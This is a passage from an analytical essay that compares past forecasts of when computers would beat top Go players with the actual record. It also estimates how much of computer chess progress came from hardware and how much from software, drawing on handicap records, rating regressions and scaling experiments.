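Two specialists based their estimates on judgement. Coulom told Wired in 2014 that a win was about ten years away. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage at an AI conference in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

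| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Basis | Error against March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | Perhaps a hundred years | Judgement | 81 years too late |
| 2007 | Hsu | Within ten years | Hardware | Correct, with 19 months to spare |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Four years | Trend in strength | One year too early |
| 2014 | Coulom | About ten years | Judgement | Eight years too late |
| 2014 | Bostrom | About ten years | Trend in strength | Eight years too late |
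| 2015 | Bowling | At most five years | Judgement | Correct, with almost four years to spare |

Hsu and Bowling predicted a win by a certain year, which is easier to get right than the exact year, so the table makes their forecasts look slightly better than they were. Yamashita's forecast was the most accurate of those that named a particular year.

The forecast errors also depend on which match counts. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates top human-level play to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Using that match makes the actual date 14 months later. Yamashita's forecast would then be about two years too early, Coulom's and Bostrom's would be about seven years too late, and Hsu's deadline would still be met with five months to spare.

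### What experts expected

DeepMind wrote in its paper that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. People at DeepMind and elsewhere later described this as the view of experts in general. Brundage disputed that claim the day before the match with Lee. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go and thought the claim rested on a few selected remarks, including Coulom's. His counterexamples were Bowling's answer and a meeting of game-AI specialists about a year earlier. Alex Champandard said people there generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

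Brundage's counterexamples show that specialists disagreed, but not how many held each view. They are no more systematic than the remarks he criticised, and he had already argued in public that Coulom was too pessimistic.

Some leading Go programmers were also optimistic without naming a date. In *Go-bot, Go* (July 2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto expected programs to play as well as human grandmasters "eventually". All three had worked on computer games, and they called the Go program Fuego their own. They noted that progress had slowed over the previous few years, after rapid gains when researchers first applied Monte Carlo methods.

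There was at least one poll, but the voters were Go players on an internet forum and the milestone was more modest. In March 2012, forum member yoyoma (2012) asked in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* when a program would consistently hold 7 dan on KGS. Of the 27 voters, 22 expected this within two years and another two within three. Zen first reached the rank after three years and ten months, and no voter had chosen the option that covered this date.

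These players were too optimistic about the next dan, but some still expected the final goal to take much longer. A year earlier, in yoyoma's discussion *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one member called the programs' progress "stunning" and wouldn't have been surprised by 6 dan within the year, but guessed that better-than-human play was perhaps ten years off.

Brundage also questioned how much the experts' surprise mattered, since research on forecasting had found that formal models usually beat intuition, and the few extrapolations for Go had been fairly accurate. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule" on reported performance, and doubted that any extrapolation would have given ten years or more. He admitted that he hadn't looked closely at what such forecasts would have shown at different times, but they can be reconstructed from surviving records.

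### Handicap games and server ranks

The longest record is computer-go.info's list of public games between people and leading programs. The handicaps in these games give a rough measure of the programs' strength. computer-go.info treats a professional 1 dan as equal to an amateur 6⅓ dan and adds a third of a grade for each further professional dan, so a professional 9 dan equals an amateur 9 dan. It values a handicap of n stones at n − ½ grades. A program that is level with a professional 9 dan at four stones is therefore at about

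$$9 - 3.5 = 5.5 \text{ dan}$$

The table applies this rule to some of the programs' wins. On this scale 1 is 1 dan and 0 is 1 kyu.

| Date | Losing professional | Program | Handicap | Program's implied dan | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | MoGo | 9 | 0.2 | 3,200 |
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Zen | 6 | 1.8 | 26 |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen | 5 | 3.5 | 26 |
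| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 5.5 | 22 |
| March 2015 | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | DolBaram | 4 | 5.5 | Not listed |
| February 2016 | Atsushi Ida, 8 dan | Zen | 4 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 23 March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | Zen | 3 | 6.5 | Not listed |

The programs gained more than five grades between 2008 and 2012, then almost nothing until after AlphaGo's match with Lee. Each row is a single game, but other results also suggest little progress in that period. In both 2013 and 2014, two leading programs each played a 9 dan at four stones, and each year one won and the other lost. Two days after beating DolBaram's rivals to a place in the 2015 event, Crazy Stone lost to Cho at three stones. That result also appears in a separate list at CWI, a Dutch research institute.

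 Crazy Stone had won that year's qualifying tournament, with DolBaram second, so neither was a weak example of its time.

Ranks on the KGS server show the same slowdown. Zen reached 1 dan around mid-2009, 3 dan in August 2010, 5 dan in June 2011 and 6 dan in March 2012. It did not reach 7 dan until 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. At first this rank was based mainly on handicap games against weaker players, but within three days Zen had beaten two players ranked 7 dan and two ranked 8 dan.

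Zen's gain reportedly came from neural networks, according to Brundage. DarkForest had also climbed two or three dan in a few months, to a solid 5 dan. Progress in computer Go was therefore speeding up again before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo.

### Very different machines

The main weakness of both records is that the programs ran on very different machines. In 2008, MoGo needed 3,200 processor cores to beat an 8 dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. In 2012, Zen beat a 9 dan with a four-stone handicap on 22 cores, less than a hundredth as many. If both programs had used the same hardware, the improvement would probably look even steeper.

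Zen's hardware changed little during the flat stretch after 2012. It used 22 cores in March 2012 and 20 faster ones in February 2016, so its results show what a very small team could do with a few personal computers or one server. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and used more than a thousand processors. Brundage argued that forecasters should have expected some gain beyond the existing trend once a company put that much staff, data and hardware into the problem.

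A bet on computer Go shows how much the result can depend on the choice of program and machine. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 to settle a $1,000 bet. Thirteen months later he lost a rerun 3–1 to Zen, which ran on 12 cores. As yoyoma noted, the cluster Zen had used to reach 5 dan on KGS was too expensive to qualify under the original bet.

Time limits also affect the forecast. Zen earned its highest ranks in fast games, with about 15 seconds per move, and usually played about one stone worse in slower ones. The version that played slower games reached 5 dan seven months after the fast one. Lee and AlphaGo had two hours each, so a forecast based on the fast ranks would tend to give a date somewhat too early.

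### Extending the trend from 2012 and 2015

An extrapolation also needs an estimate of how far the leading programs were behind Lee. The handicap games suggest 3.5 grades, because programs were roughly level with professional 9 dans when given four stones. This is probably too low, because professionals keep their rank as they age and some of these opponents were well past their best.

DeepMind's rating scale gives a larger distance. Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan on KGS, had a rating of 1,929, and Brundage put Lee at around 3,500. At 230 points per dan, the gap is

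$$\frac{3500 - 1929}{230} \approx 6.8 \text{ dan}$$

This estimate is probably too high, because the top ranks seem to be closer in strength than the conversion assumes, or a stone seems to be worth more rating points at that level. The true distance should lie between the two figures.

The time left is the distance divided by the yearly gain. From August 2008 to March 2012, for instance, the handicap record shows a gain of 5.3 grades in 3.6 years, or about 1.5 a year. At that rate, the shorter distance would take 2.4 years and the longer one 4.6. For the forecast from January 2016, both distances are one dan shorter because Zen had reached 7 dan.

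| Forecast from | Record used | Gain per year | Date with the shorter distance | Date with the longer distance | AlphaGo's win in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Handicap games since 2008 | 1.5 | Mid-2014 | Late 2016 | 20 months late to 7 months early |
| March 2012 | KGS ranks since 2009 | 1.8 | Early 2014 | End of 2015 | 2 years to 3 months late |
| March 2015 | Handicap games since 2008 | 0.8 | Mid-2019 | Late 2023 | 3 to 7½ years early |
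| March 2015 | KGS ranks since 2009 | 0.9 | Spring 2019 | Early 2023 | 3 to 7 years early |
| January 2016 | KGS ranks since 2009 | 0.9 | Late 2018 | Mid-2022 | 2½ to 6½ years early |

A forecaster in 2012 would have got the date of AlphaGo's win about right. One in 2015 would have been several years too late, because the slowdown had roughly halved the average rate of progress and the programs were no closer to Lee's strength. A forecaster who used only the results from 2012 to 2015 would have found no progress and could not have given a date.

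Zen's promotion in January 2016 changes the long-run forecast by only about half a year, because one more dan has little effect on an average over almost seven years. Recent gains suggest a much earlier date. If DarkForest's improvement amounted to 2.5 dan in six months and Zen had improved at that pace, Zen would have reached Lee's level between mid-2016 and spring 2017. A few months of results from one program are weak evidence for such a rate, but no other evidence reflected the new method.

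Other programs did improve quickly. In July 2016 Zen beat a professional 9 dan with a two-stone handicap, and later that year it won one of three even games against Cho. In March 2017 DeepZenGo and a Chinese program, Fine Art, each beat the professional 7 dan Ryo Ichiriki without a handicap. This puts AlphaGo roughly a year ahead of its competitors, but they could learn from DeepMind's published paper and would probably have taken longer without it. Zen had added its own value network by the time it reached 8 dan, according to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d*.

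The older handicap record gives a surprisingly good forecast. In the Ing challenge, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 in 1997, or one stone a year. Handtalk was then at about 6 kyu, 11 grades below Zen's 6 dan in 2012. Adding the gap between Zen and Lee puts Handtalk 14.5 to 17.8 grades below Lee. At one grade a year, a program would have reached Lee's level between 2012 and 2015. By this measure AlphaGo was between six months and four years late. The forecast would have looked doubtful soon after 1997, because the leading programs lost all nine of their games at nine stones from 1998 to 2000. But its rate of one stone a year matches Grace's average for three decades.

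AlphaGo was about on time by the 2012 trend and three to seven and a half years early by the 2015 trend, so neither trend puts it a full decade ahead. The three-year figure, which uses the shorter distance to Lee, agrees with Brundage's estimate of a few years. The longer distance gives seven and a half years, which is closer to Coulom's ten years than Brundage expected.

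## How much of the progress in computer chess came from faster machines

Chess is better than Go for separating the effects of hardware and software. Chess programs improved in small steps over sixty years, and many old ones still run, so anyone can test a new program at an old machine's speed or run an old program on a faster machine. Chess programmers have long disagreed about which mattered more. A forum post by michiguel in *Hardware vs Software* quotes an account of a 2008 tournament at which one programmer reportedly credited hardware with the rise in ratings. The colleague who told the story objected that alpha-beta search had cut the effective number of moves per position from 40 to 6. But that reduction dates from the early decades of computer chess, and ratings kept rising long afterwards.

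Regan describes some of the other software improvements. A transposition table stores the values of positions already searched, so the program can reuse them when a different order of moves leads to the same position. With late move reductions, the program ranks the moves using the previous, shallower search, then searches only the first few to full depth. It may overlook a good move near the bottom of the list, but it can search the top moves much deeper.

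### Estimates from the historical record

Grace suggested estimating software progress by subtracting the part due to hardware from the total gain. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and the evidence was consistent with hardware supplying about half of that. Across the six fields she studied, which included factoring large numbers and physics simulations, the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware, so hardware supplied between half and two-thirds of the total gain.

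The estimate for chess is very uncertain because nobody knew how many rating points a faster processor added. Programmers on chess forums estimated 60 points for each doubling of speed. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association switched to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit system instead of a 32-bit one, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Grace attributed about 30 of those points to the 64-bit system and 30 to 60 to each doubling of the cores, which left between 0 and 30 for the doubling in speed. If speed doubles every two years, hardware adds 30 points a year by the forum estimate and at most 15 by Grace's.

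Thompson and colleagues instead fitted a line to the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs. Multiplying their 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power by its growth of 0.14 powers of ten a year gives

$$0.14 \times 242 \approx 34 \text{ points a year}$$

Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year in total, so the line implies that computing power accounted for 90% of the gain and everything else for less than 4 points a year. The researchers mentioned better algorithms as one source of the variation in ratings that computing power didn't explain.

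Programs have gained much more than 4 points a year on unchanged hardware. Grace compared programs using a rating list in which they all run on equivalent hardware. The best program of 2013 was 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best of early 2006. That is about 37 points a year from software alone, although nearly all of the gain came in one jump.

### Why a regression can't separate the two causes

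In a regression of ratings on computing power, the estimated effect of hardware includes the effect of anything else that improved at the same time. Suppose that a tenfold increase in speed adds only 121 points, and that better programming adds 17 points a year. At the historical rate, computing power takes about seven years to grow tenfold, and in that time programming adds another 121 points. The regression estimate would be 242 points per tenfold increase, even though half of them came from software.

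Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, but that doesn't show how much of the progress came from hardware, because almost anything that rose steadily between 1957 and 2019 would explain most of the variation. The calendar year alone explains 88% of the variation in computing power. Only the few programs that ran on unusually fast or slow machines for their time provide information about the separate effect of hardware. Adding the year to the regression would roughly triple the standard error on the 242 points, from 16 to about 46, and the year is also a poor measure of software quality.

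In an older calculation, David Levy and Monty Newborn found that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware made possible. They took this as support for the estimate of 200 points per ply. Grace pointed out that this interpretation would also require roughly no software progress in those eleven years, which she thought implausible.

The unit of computing power also mixes the effects of faster machines and better programs, because Thompson and colleagues measured it for chess in positions per second. Speeding up the code that finds legal moves will raise this number on the same hardware, and adding chess knowledge to the evaluation function may lower it while making the program stronger.

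Thompson and colleagues gave two reasons, separate from their regression, to believe that computing power causes better play. They argued that experiments in each field had already established this, and that people wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster computers that didn't help. They acknowledged that the first argument may be weaker for chess after 1997, because spending on hardware fell and programmers may have taken less care to prove that extra computing power helped. Both arguments are good evidence that faster machines help, but neither shows that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points by itself. In their conclusion, they also credited computing power with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so the share of progress they attributed to hardware includes some software improvements.

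### A modern program at the speed of old machines

A more direct method is to run a modern program at the speed of an old computer. Limiting the number of positions the program may examine has nearly the same effect as using the old computer. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), a contributor to the forum LessWrong did this with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs that didn't use a neural network. Stockfish 8 played 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs.

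Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A 486 processor introduced in 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS. With modern software, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, running at less than 1/5,000 of the lowest estimate of Deep Blue's speed. Hippke put the hardware overhang in chess at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap was smaller on the slowest machines, where no program plays well.

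*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) moved the date from 1994 to 1997 by replacing MIPS with Stockfish's actual speed on old processors. Ordinary desktop programs reached the same strength in about 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years.

The revised date depends heavily on how much time the program has for each move. In Hippke's results, Stockfish is rated 2802 when it searches 68,300 positions per move and 2977 when it searches 136,500. A rating of 2850 therefore takes about 83,000 positions per move. The speeds in the post are 1,000 positions per second for a 386 processor of 1989, 6,200 for a Pentium of 1995 and 127,000 for a Pentium III of 1999. Interpolating between these speeds gives the following dates.

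| Thinking time per move | Positions per second needed | Year a desktop processor was fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 460 | Before 1989 |
| 22.5 seconds | 3,700 | 1993 |
| 3 seconds | 28,000 | 1997 |
| 1 second | 83,000 | 1998 |

Hippke asked when a home computer could have searched this many positions in a usual tournament game, but Hippke's answer, 1997, corresponds to about three seconds a move. A classical game allows three minutes a move, and at that pace the 386 of 1989 was already more than twice as fast as necessary, so the overhang would be at least 17 years.

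These dates are rough. Hippke warned that the speeds for old machines could be wrong by a factor of a few. If they were all five times too high, the date at three minutes a move would be about 1992. The starting rating of 3302 also comes from games between programs and may not match the human scale. But if it were 100 points too high, Stockfish would need about 120,000 positions per move, which the 386 could still search in three minutes.

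Another error makes Stockfish look too weak at low speeds. Hippke estimated the loss from each halving of computing power by playing Stockfish against itself, which exaggerates differences in strength. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 13 was 631 points stronger than version 3, but the gap was 379 points on a rating list with many different opponents. If Hippke's results are exaggerated in the same way, Stockfish needs even less computing power to match Kasparov.

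Differences in memory are harder to allow for. The first experiment kept memory constant, although old machines had far less. A programmer quoted by Hull in *harware vs software advances* noted that some new programs may not run on old hardware because their tables are too large. Hippke had to recompile Stockfish for the simpler instructions of the oldest processors, but thought that adapting it properly to those processors might make it a few times faster.

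### How the gain from speed shrinks

In the same results, doubling Stockfish's computing power added 335 points at the slowest speed and 14 at the fastest. The gains from single doublings are noisy, partly because some are based on only 100 games, so it is safer to group them.

| Positions per move | Rise in rating | Average per doubling | Equivalent per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 | 747 |
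| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 | 335 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 | 81 |

The value of a tenfold increase falls by a factor of nine from the first group to the last. The 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found and the 200 that the Deep Blue team assumed are both somewhere in the middle of that range, so neither figure applies to every group.

The curve for Stockfish bends a lot, but the historical record follows a fairly straight line, partly because each point in it is a different program. As machines became faster, programmers replaced programs that had stopped gaining much from extra speed with ones that could still use it. These software changes are a further reason not to treat the line's slope as the effect of hardware.

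Some of the flattening probably comes from chess itself. Very strong players draw more often, so even a large advantage in speed produces fewer wins, as Heinz found with Fritz. But the point where the curve flattens depends on the program. Houdini 3 still gained about 70 points per doubling at 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gain had already fallen below that at about 1 million positions.

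Testing methods may explain some of this difference. Hippke noted that most Stockfish tests use games of about 30 seconds, because developers need thousands of games to check each change. They may therefore have tuned the program to play well when it searches relatively few positions. But they also have a reason to improve its play in longer games, since important competitions allow up to 90 minutes.

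### An old program on a new machine

The opposite experiment is to run an old program on a modern machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) describes an attempt with Rebel 6, from a series of programs that were among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Fritz was an obvious choice, but versions from before 2001 can't communicate with modern testing software. Rebel lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish overnight.

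A result like that shows only that the gap is very large. Rebel's rating on a 1990s processor was 1,129 points below Stockfish 13's, and nobody knew how much of this gap the new machine had closed. Hippke estimated that collecting just ten draws would take about 15 days on one processor core. Slowing Stockfish down until the games became even would have been quicker, but it would have repeated the earlier experiment.

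Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power as the new one to play equally well (uncertainty range 30 to 35). Over the same eight years, Stockfish's speed on good desktop processors costing less than about $1,000 rose from 10 million to 78 million positions per second, a factor of about 8. Software therefore contributed more than hardware in this period, about five doublings compared with three.

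Measured in rating points, software's lead is probably larger than Hippke reported. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. Hippke compared this with the 379-point gap on the independent rating list and the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's tests, and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress. But both of those gaps are between programs on equal hardware, so they measure software alone. The total gain over the eight years is the software gap plus the 189 points from hardware:

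$$\frac{189}{379 + 189} \approx 33\% \qquad \frac{189}{631 + 189} \approx 23\%$$

Hardware therefore supplied between a quarter and a third of the gain, with software supplying the rest.

The experiment covers only games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the result to hold for slower games but didn't test this. The programmer whom Hull quotes expected new programs to do relatively better at 40 moves in two hours than in fast games. That would increase software's share of the progress.

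Other parts of a modern chess system made little difference. Hippke estimated that endgame tables, which store perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, added about 50 points. Extra memory added only a few points for Stockfish, and opening books had a small effect. Letting a program calculate during its opponent's turn had the same effect as giving it about 30% more time.

### Software written for bigger computers

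Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, prompted these later experiments. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) he offered up to $10,000 for a good measurement. He wanted to know how easy it is to improve software so that he could estimate what a large increase in research effort would achieve. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers.

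The third part arises because a new program may be better than an old one only on a fast machine, and may even be worse on a slow one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) illustrate this in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* with two methods of sorting or searching a list of N items. If the first takes N² steps and the second takes 1,000 × N, the first is faster for lists of fewer than 1,000 items and the second is faster for longer ones. A programmer who switches to the second method once computers can handle long lists is adapting to the hardware, since the same switch would have been a mistake ten years earlier.

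Some chess programming methods became more useful as hardware improved. Regan notes that programmers had discussed bitboards since the late 1950s. A bitboard represents the 64 squares of the board as one 64-digit binary number, so a processor that handles 64 digits at once can update a rook's possible moves in two steps. The method became clearly the best choice only when 64-bit processors arrived. Neural networks are a more recent example. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses one, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor. It lost more strength than Stockfish on slow machines and gained slightly more on fast ones.

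Christiano proposed two matches to measure adaptation, the fitting of programs to faster computers. In the first, the programs play on the old machine, and the experimenter finds how much less computing power the new program can use and still win. This factor measures improvements that would have helped at the time. In the second, they play on the new machine, and the experimenter finds how much more computing power the old program needs to compete. This factor also includes adaptation, so if it is much larger than the first, adaptation accounts for a lot of the apparent software progress.

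Christiano later used Hippke's measurements to make the first comparison for Fritz, which had won the world computer chess championship in 1995. He used Stockfish 8 instead of a newer version with a neural network to exclude the computation used in development. Modern software would have cut the computing cost of winning that championship to about a fiftieth of what the winner spent, and modern hardware would have cut it to far less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore supplied most of the saving, with more than ten doublings compared with between five and six from software.

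The answer reverses if the target is the playing strength of 2015. Christiano noted that the old programs basically can't reach it, however much computing power they have. Past a certain point, each doubling of speed adds so little that no practical number of doublings closes the gap, so almost all of the progress is credited to software. The same history therefore gives different answers depending on the level of play at which hardware and software are compared.

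A reply to Christiano's comparison explained this with a toy model. Suppose a program's rating R depends on computing power C and time t as

$$R = \log(\log C) + t$$

The double logarithm gives strongly diminishing returns to computing power, and the second term is steady progress in software. If computing power grows exponentially, log C is proportional to t. Choosing units to make them equal, the rate of improvement is

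$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{1}{t} + 1$$

Hardware contributes 1/t to the rate of improvement and software contributes 1. At t = 0.5, hardware is improving play twice as fast as software, but at t = 4 it is improving play only a quarter as fast, even though computers keep getting faster at the same rate. The model leaves out all the constants, so it can't be used to work out when software began contributing more than hardware in chess, but it fits the difference between the Fritz comparison and the later one between versions of Stockfish.

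Erdil and Besiroglu found the same problem in image recognition. They estimated how quickly better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a program to a given accuracy. The computation needed for 60% accuracy halved about every eight months, while for 88% it halved in less than a month. An early program might need an enormous amount of computation to reach the higher accuracy, so a demanding target makes better algorithms look much more important.

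The split between hardware and software also depends on which is upgraded first. Suppose an old program on an old machine has a rating of 2400, and a new program on a new machine has 3500. The new program on the old machine reaches 2900, and the old program on the new machine reaches 2800. Upgrading the software first credits it with 500 of the 1,100 points and leaves 600 for the hardware. Upgrading the hardware first credits it with 400 and leaves 700 for the software. Averaging over the two orders gives 600 points to software and 500 to hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu used this kind of average, known as a Shapley value, for image recognition. It's a reasonable convention, but when hardware and software each make the other more useful, which one contributed more can still depend on the order.

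Tom Adamczewski studied the same question in 2022, comparing programs at a fixed processor speed. Erdil and Besiroglu say in one place that he found hardware roughly twice as important as software, which would give it about two-thirds of the progress. In another they say that hardware accounted for slightly more of the improvement than software, which would give it just over half. Both shares are well below the 90% implied by the regression and well above hardware's share between Stockfish 3 and 13.

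A forecaster in 1990 would have wanted to know how much hardware speedups would improve the programs of the next few years. Faster machines helped programs around Kasparov's level a lot. Even Stockfish 8 gains about 100 rating points per doubling of speed between 2800 and 3200. The gains are low mainly above 3200, far beyond any human player. So the evidence that software contributed most of the recent progress doesn't show that it contributed most of the progress up to 1997.

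### Could anyone have used the overhang?

Hippke's experiments show that the machines of the early 1990s could have played at Kasparov's level with the right program, but not that anyone could have written that program at the time. Some of the knowledge in Stockfish was gained using later computers. According to Regan, programmers had come to set the weights in evaluation functions by massive testing, while earlier programmers had relied more on their own judgement.

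A thousand test games at 30 seconds per side take about 17 hours on the four-core processor of about 2020 that Hippke describes, which examines 7.8 million positions per second. The Pentium of 1995 examined 6,200 per second, so it would have needed more than two years to play the same games while examining the same number of positions. A programmer needs such a test for many separate changes. In 1995, a programmer could have used shorter games or borrowed more machines, but would still have tested far fewer ideas.

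Newer versions of Stockfish depend even more directly on computing done during development. Since version 12, they have evaluated positions with a neural network that developers train beforehand on many positions. Some of the five doublings between versions 3 and 13 that are credited to software therefore came from hardware that the comparison leaves out. For this reason, Christiano wanted to exclude anything that took more computation to produce than the old programmers could have afforded.

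Chess had a hardware overhang in the sense that existing machines could have run stronger programs, but some of the improvements could be developed only after computers had become faster. This partly supports the hardware view over the claim that programmers in 1990 merely lacked the right ideas. However, discovering late move reductions and better search rules took much less computation than training a network, and nobody has measured how much of Stockfish's advantage a programmer with only 1990s machines could have found.

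## Was Go waiting for an idea or for faster machines?

A third view of AlphaGo combines the first two. It holds that a method performs no better than older ones until machines are fast enough to make it workable. The milestone therefore requires both the idea and the hardware, and either can delay it.

The day before the match with Lee, Brundage argued that AlphaGo's algorithms would probably have failed to produce a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier, and that the project had perhaps only just begun to make sense. The smallest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests had 48 CPUs and one GPU, and he judged it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. He knew of no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs, although the biggest version of Facebook's DarkForest used 64 GPUs.

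Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued more generally in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if another idea is better. Deep neural networks were one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks succeeded only after GPUs, developed for video games, turned out to run them well. Christiano asked about chess whether better software is partly software adapted to bigger computers, and the same question applies here.

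If this view is right, AlphaGo's networks should have helped it little on a small machine and a lot on a larger one.

### AlphaGo on small and large machines

Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo on machines of different sizes at two seconds per move. All the single-machine versions in the table used 40 search threads, so they followed 40 lines of play at once. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival in DeepMind's tournament, was rated 1,929 on 32 CPUs.

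| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 921 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 1,008 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 1,150 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

The one-GPU version of AlphaGo was about one amateur dan stronger than Crazy Stone and would win roughly four games in five, so Brundage's "slightly" understates the gap a little. The comparison is rough because Crazy Stone had five seconds per move and one-GPU AlphaGo had two. But DeepMind probably aligned the rating scales of the five-second and two-second tests, since the eight-GPU version has the same rating in both.

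A second GPU added 557 points, far more than any later step in the table. AlphaGo ran its playouts on CPUs and its networks on GPUs, and it added positions to the search tree only as fast as the GPUs could evaluate them. When there was only one GPU, the policy and value networks presumably had to share it and fell behind the rest of the search. The eight-GPU version gave two GPUs to the policy network and six to the value network.

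This supports the idea of a hardware threshold, but a very low one. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already about three and a half dan stronger than Crazy Stone. Brundage chose the configuration in which the networks contributed least, and one more GPU would have removed most of the effect he described.

AlphaGo's strength also depended on the number of search threads. With eight GPUs but only one thread, its rating was 2,203, so a program that couldn't search many lines at once would have left most of the hardware's capacity unused.

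Above eight GPUs, extra hardware helped much less. The largest machine had 35 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs as the eight-GPU machine, and its rating was 278 points higher, or about 180 points for each tenfold increase in hardware. The individual steps are noisy. The 64-GPU version won only 52% of its games against the eight-GPU version, and the largest version won 53% against the one with 176 GPUs, with a 95% range of 39% to 67%.

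Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's to separate the effect of the program from that of the machine. We can roughly estimate the result from the average gain that Thompson and colleagues found. Moving Crazy Stone from 32 CPUs to 1,920 would add about 440 points, bringing it to nearly 2,370. AlphaGo would still be 800 points ahead because it could also use 280 GPUs, while Crazy Stone couldn't use any.

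Brundage also extended the scaling trend from two seconds per move to about five minutes, closer to the pace of the match, and found that extra thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level of around 3,500. At 180 points per tenfold increase, 150 times as much time adds about 390 points to the largest version's 3,168, for a total of 3,560. The 4–1 win fits this forecast but doesn't test it, because DeepMind had also improved the program. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the version that played Lee had trained for several months.

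### The Go regression and the factor of 7,500

Thompson and colleagues ran a regression on 104 results for Go programs since 1990. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points (standard error 24), and the regression explained 49% of the variation in strength.

As in chess, the regression can't separate the effect of hardware from that of new ideas. Programs with neural networks are mostly recent and run on powerful machines, so some of the improvement that came from the networks is counted as an effect of computing power. When only the hardware changed, AlphaGo gained about 180 points per tenfold increase in computing power. New methods could explain part of the difference between that figure and the regression's 246, but AlphaGo was also at the top of the scale, where gains may shrink, and it lost some computing power to communication between machines.

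The data on computing power are rough as well. Thompson and colleagues say that it has doubled every year since 1990 and that it has grown about a hundred billionfold in total, but doubling every year for 30 years gives only a billionfold increase. At 246 points per tenfold increase, this hundredfold difference amounts to almost 500 points.

They also compared AlphaGo directly with Deep Blue, and estimated that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. They assumed that chips had become 100 times better, and that each of AlphaGo's chips contained 16 processors, as in IBM's machine. The chips were 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs, which are chips that Google designed for neural networks. Deep Blue had 480 special processors, so the ratio is

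$$\frac{(1{,}920 + 280 + 48) \times 16}{480} \times 100 \approx 7{,}500$$

A 7,500-fold increase is 12.9 doublings. The two matches were 226 months apart, so computing power doubled about every 18 months, the rate that Moravec had found for the 1980s. Someone who believes that hardware determines when machines reach a given level of play could take this as striking confirmation. On this view, Go simply needed 7,500 times as much computing power as chess, and machines reached that level on schedule in 2016.

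But the result depends heavily on how you count the processors. Nvidia's *Doing More with More*, a set of slides on large-scale machine learning, lists only the 48 TPUs for the version that played Lee. The CPUs and GPUs in the calculation match the largest machine in DeepMind's earlier scaling tests. Thompson and colleagues themselves warned that a single TPU has about 65,000 multiplying units, so counting each chip as 16 processors may be far too low.

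| Chips counted for AlphaGo | Processors per TPU | Ratio to Deep Blue | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 TPUs only | 16 | 160 | 31 months |
| All 2,248 chips | 16 | 7,500 | 18 months |
| All 2,248 chips | 65,000 | 660,000 | 12 months |

Nobody had predicted that Go would need 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. In 2007 Hsu estimated that it could need up to a million times Deep Blue's search speed. DeepMind also chose the size of its machine, and a single computer with eight GPUs was less than 300 rating points weaker than the largest cluster. The ratio also leaves out training, which did far more for AlphaGo than for Deep Blue. Its agreement with an 18-month doubling time is therefore very weak evidence that hardware determined when a machine would beat a top Go player.

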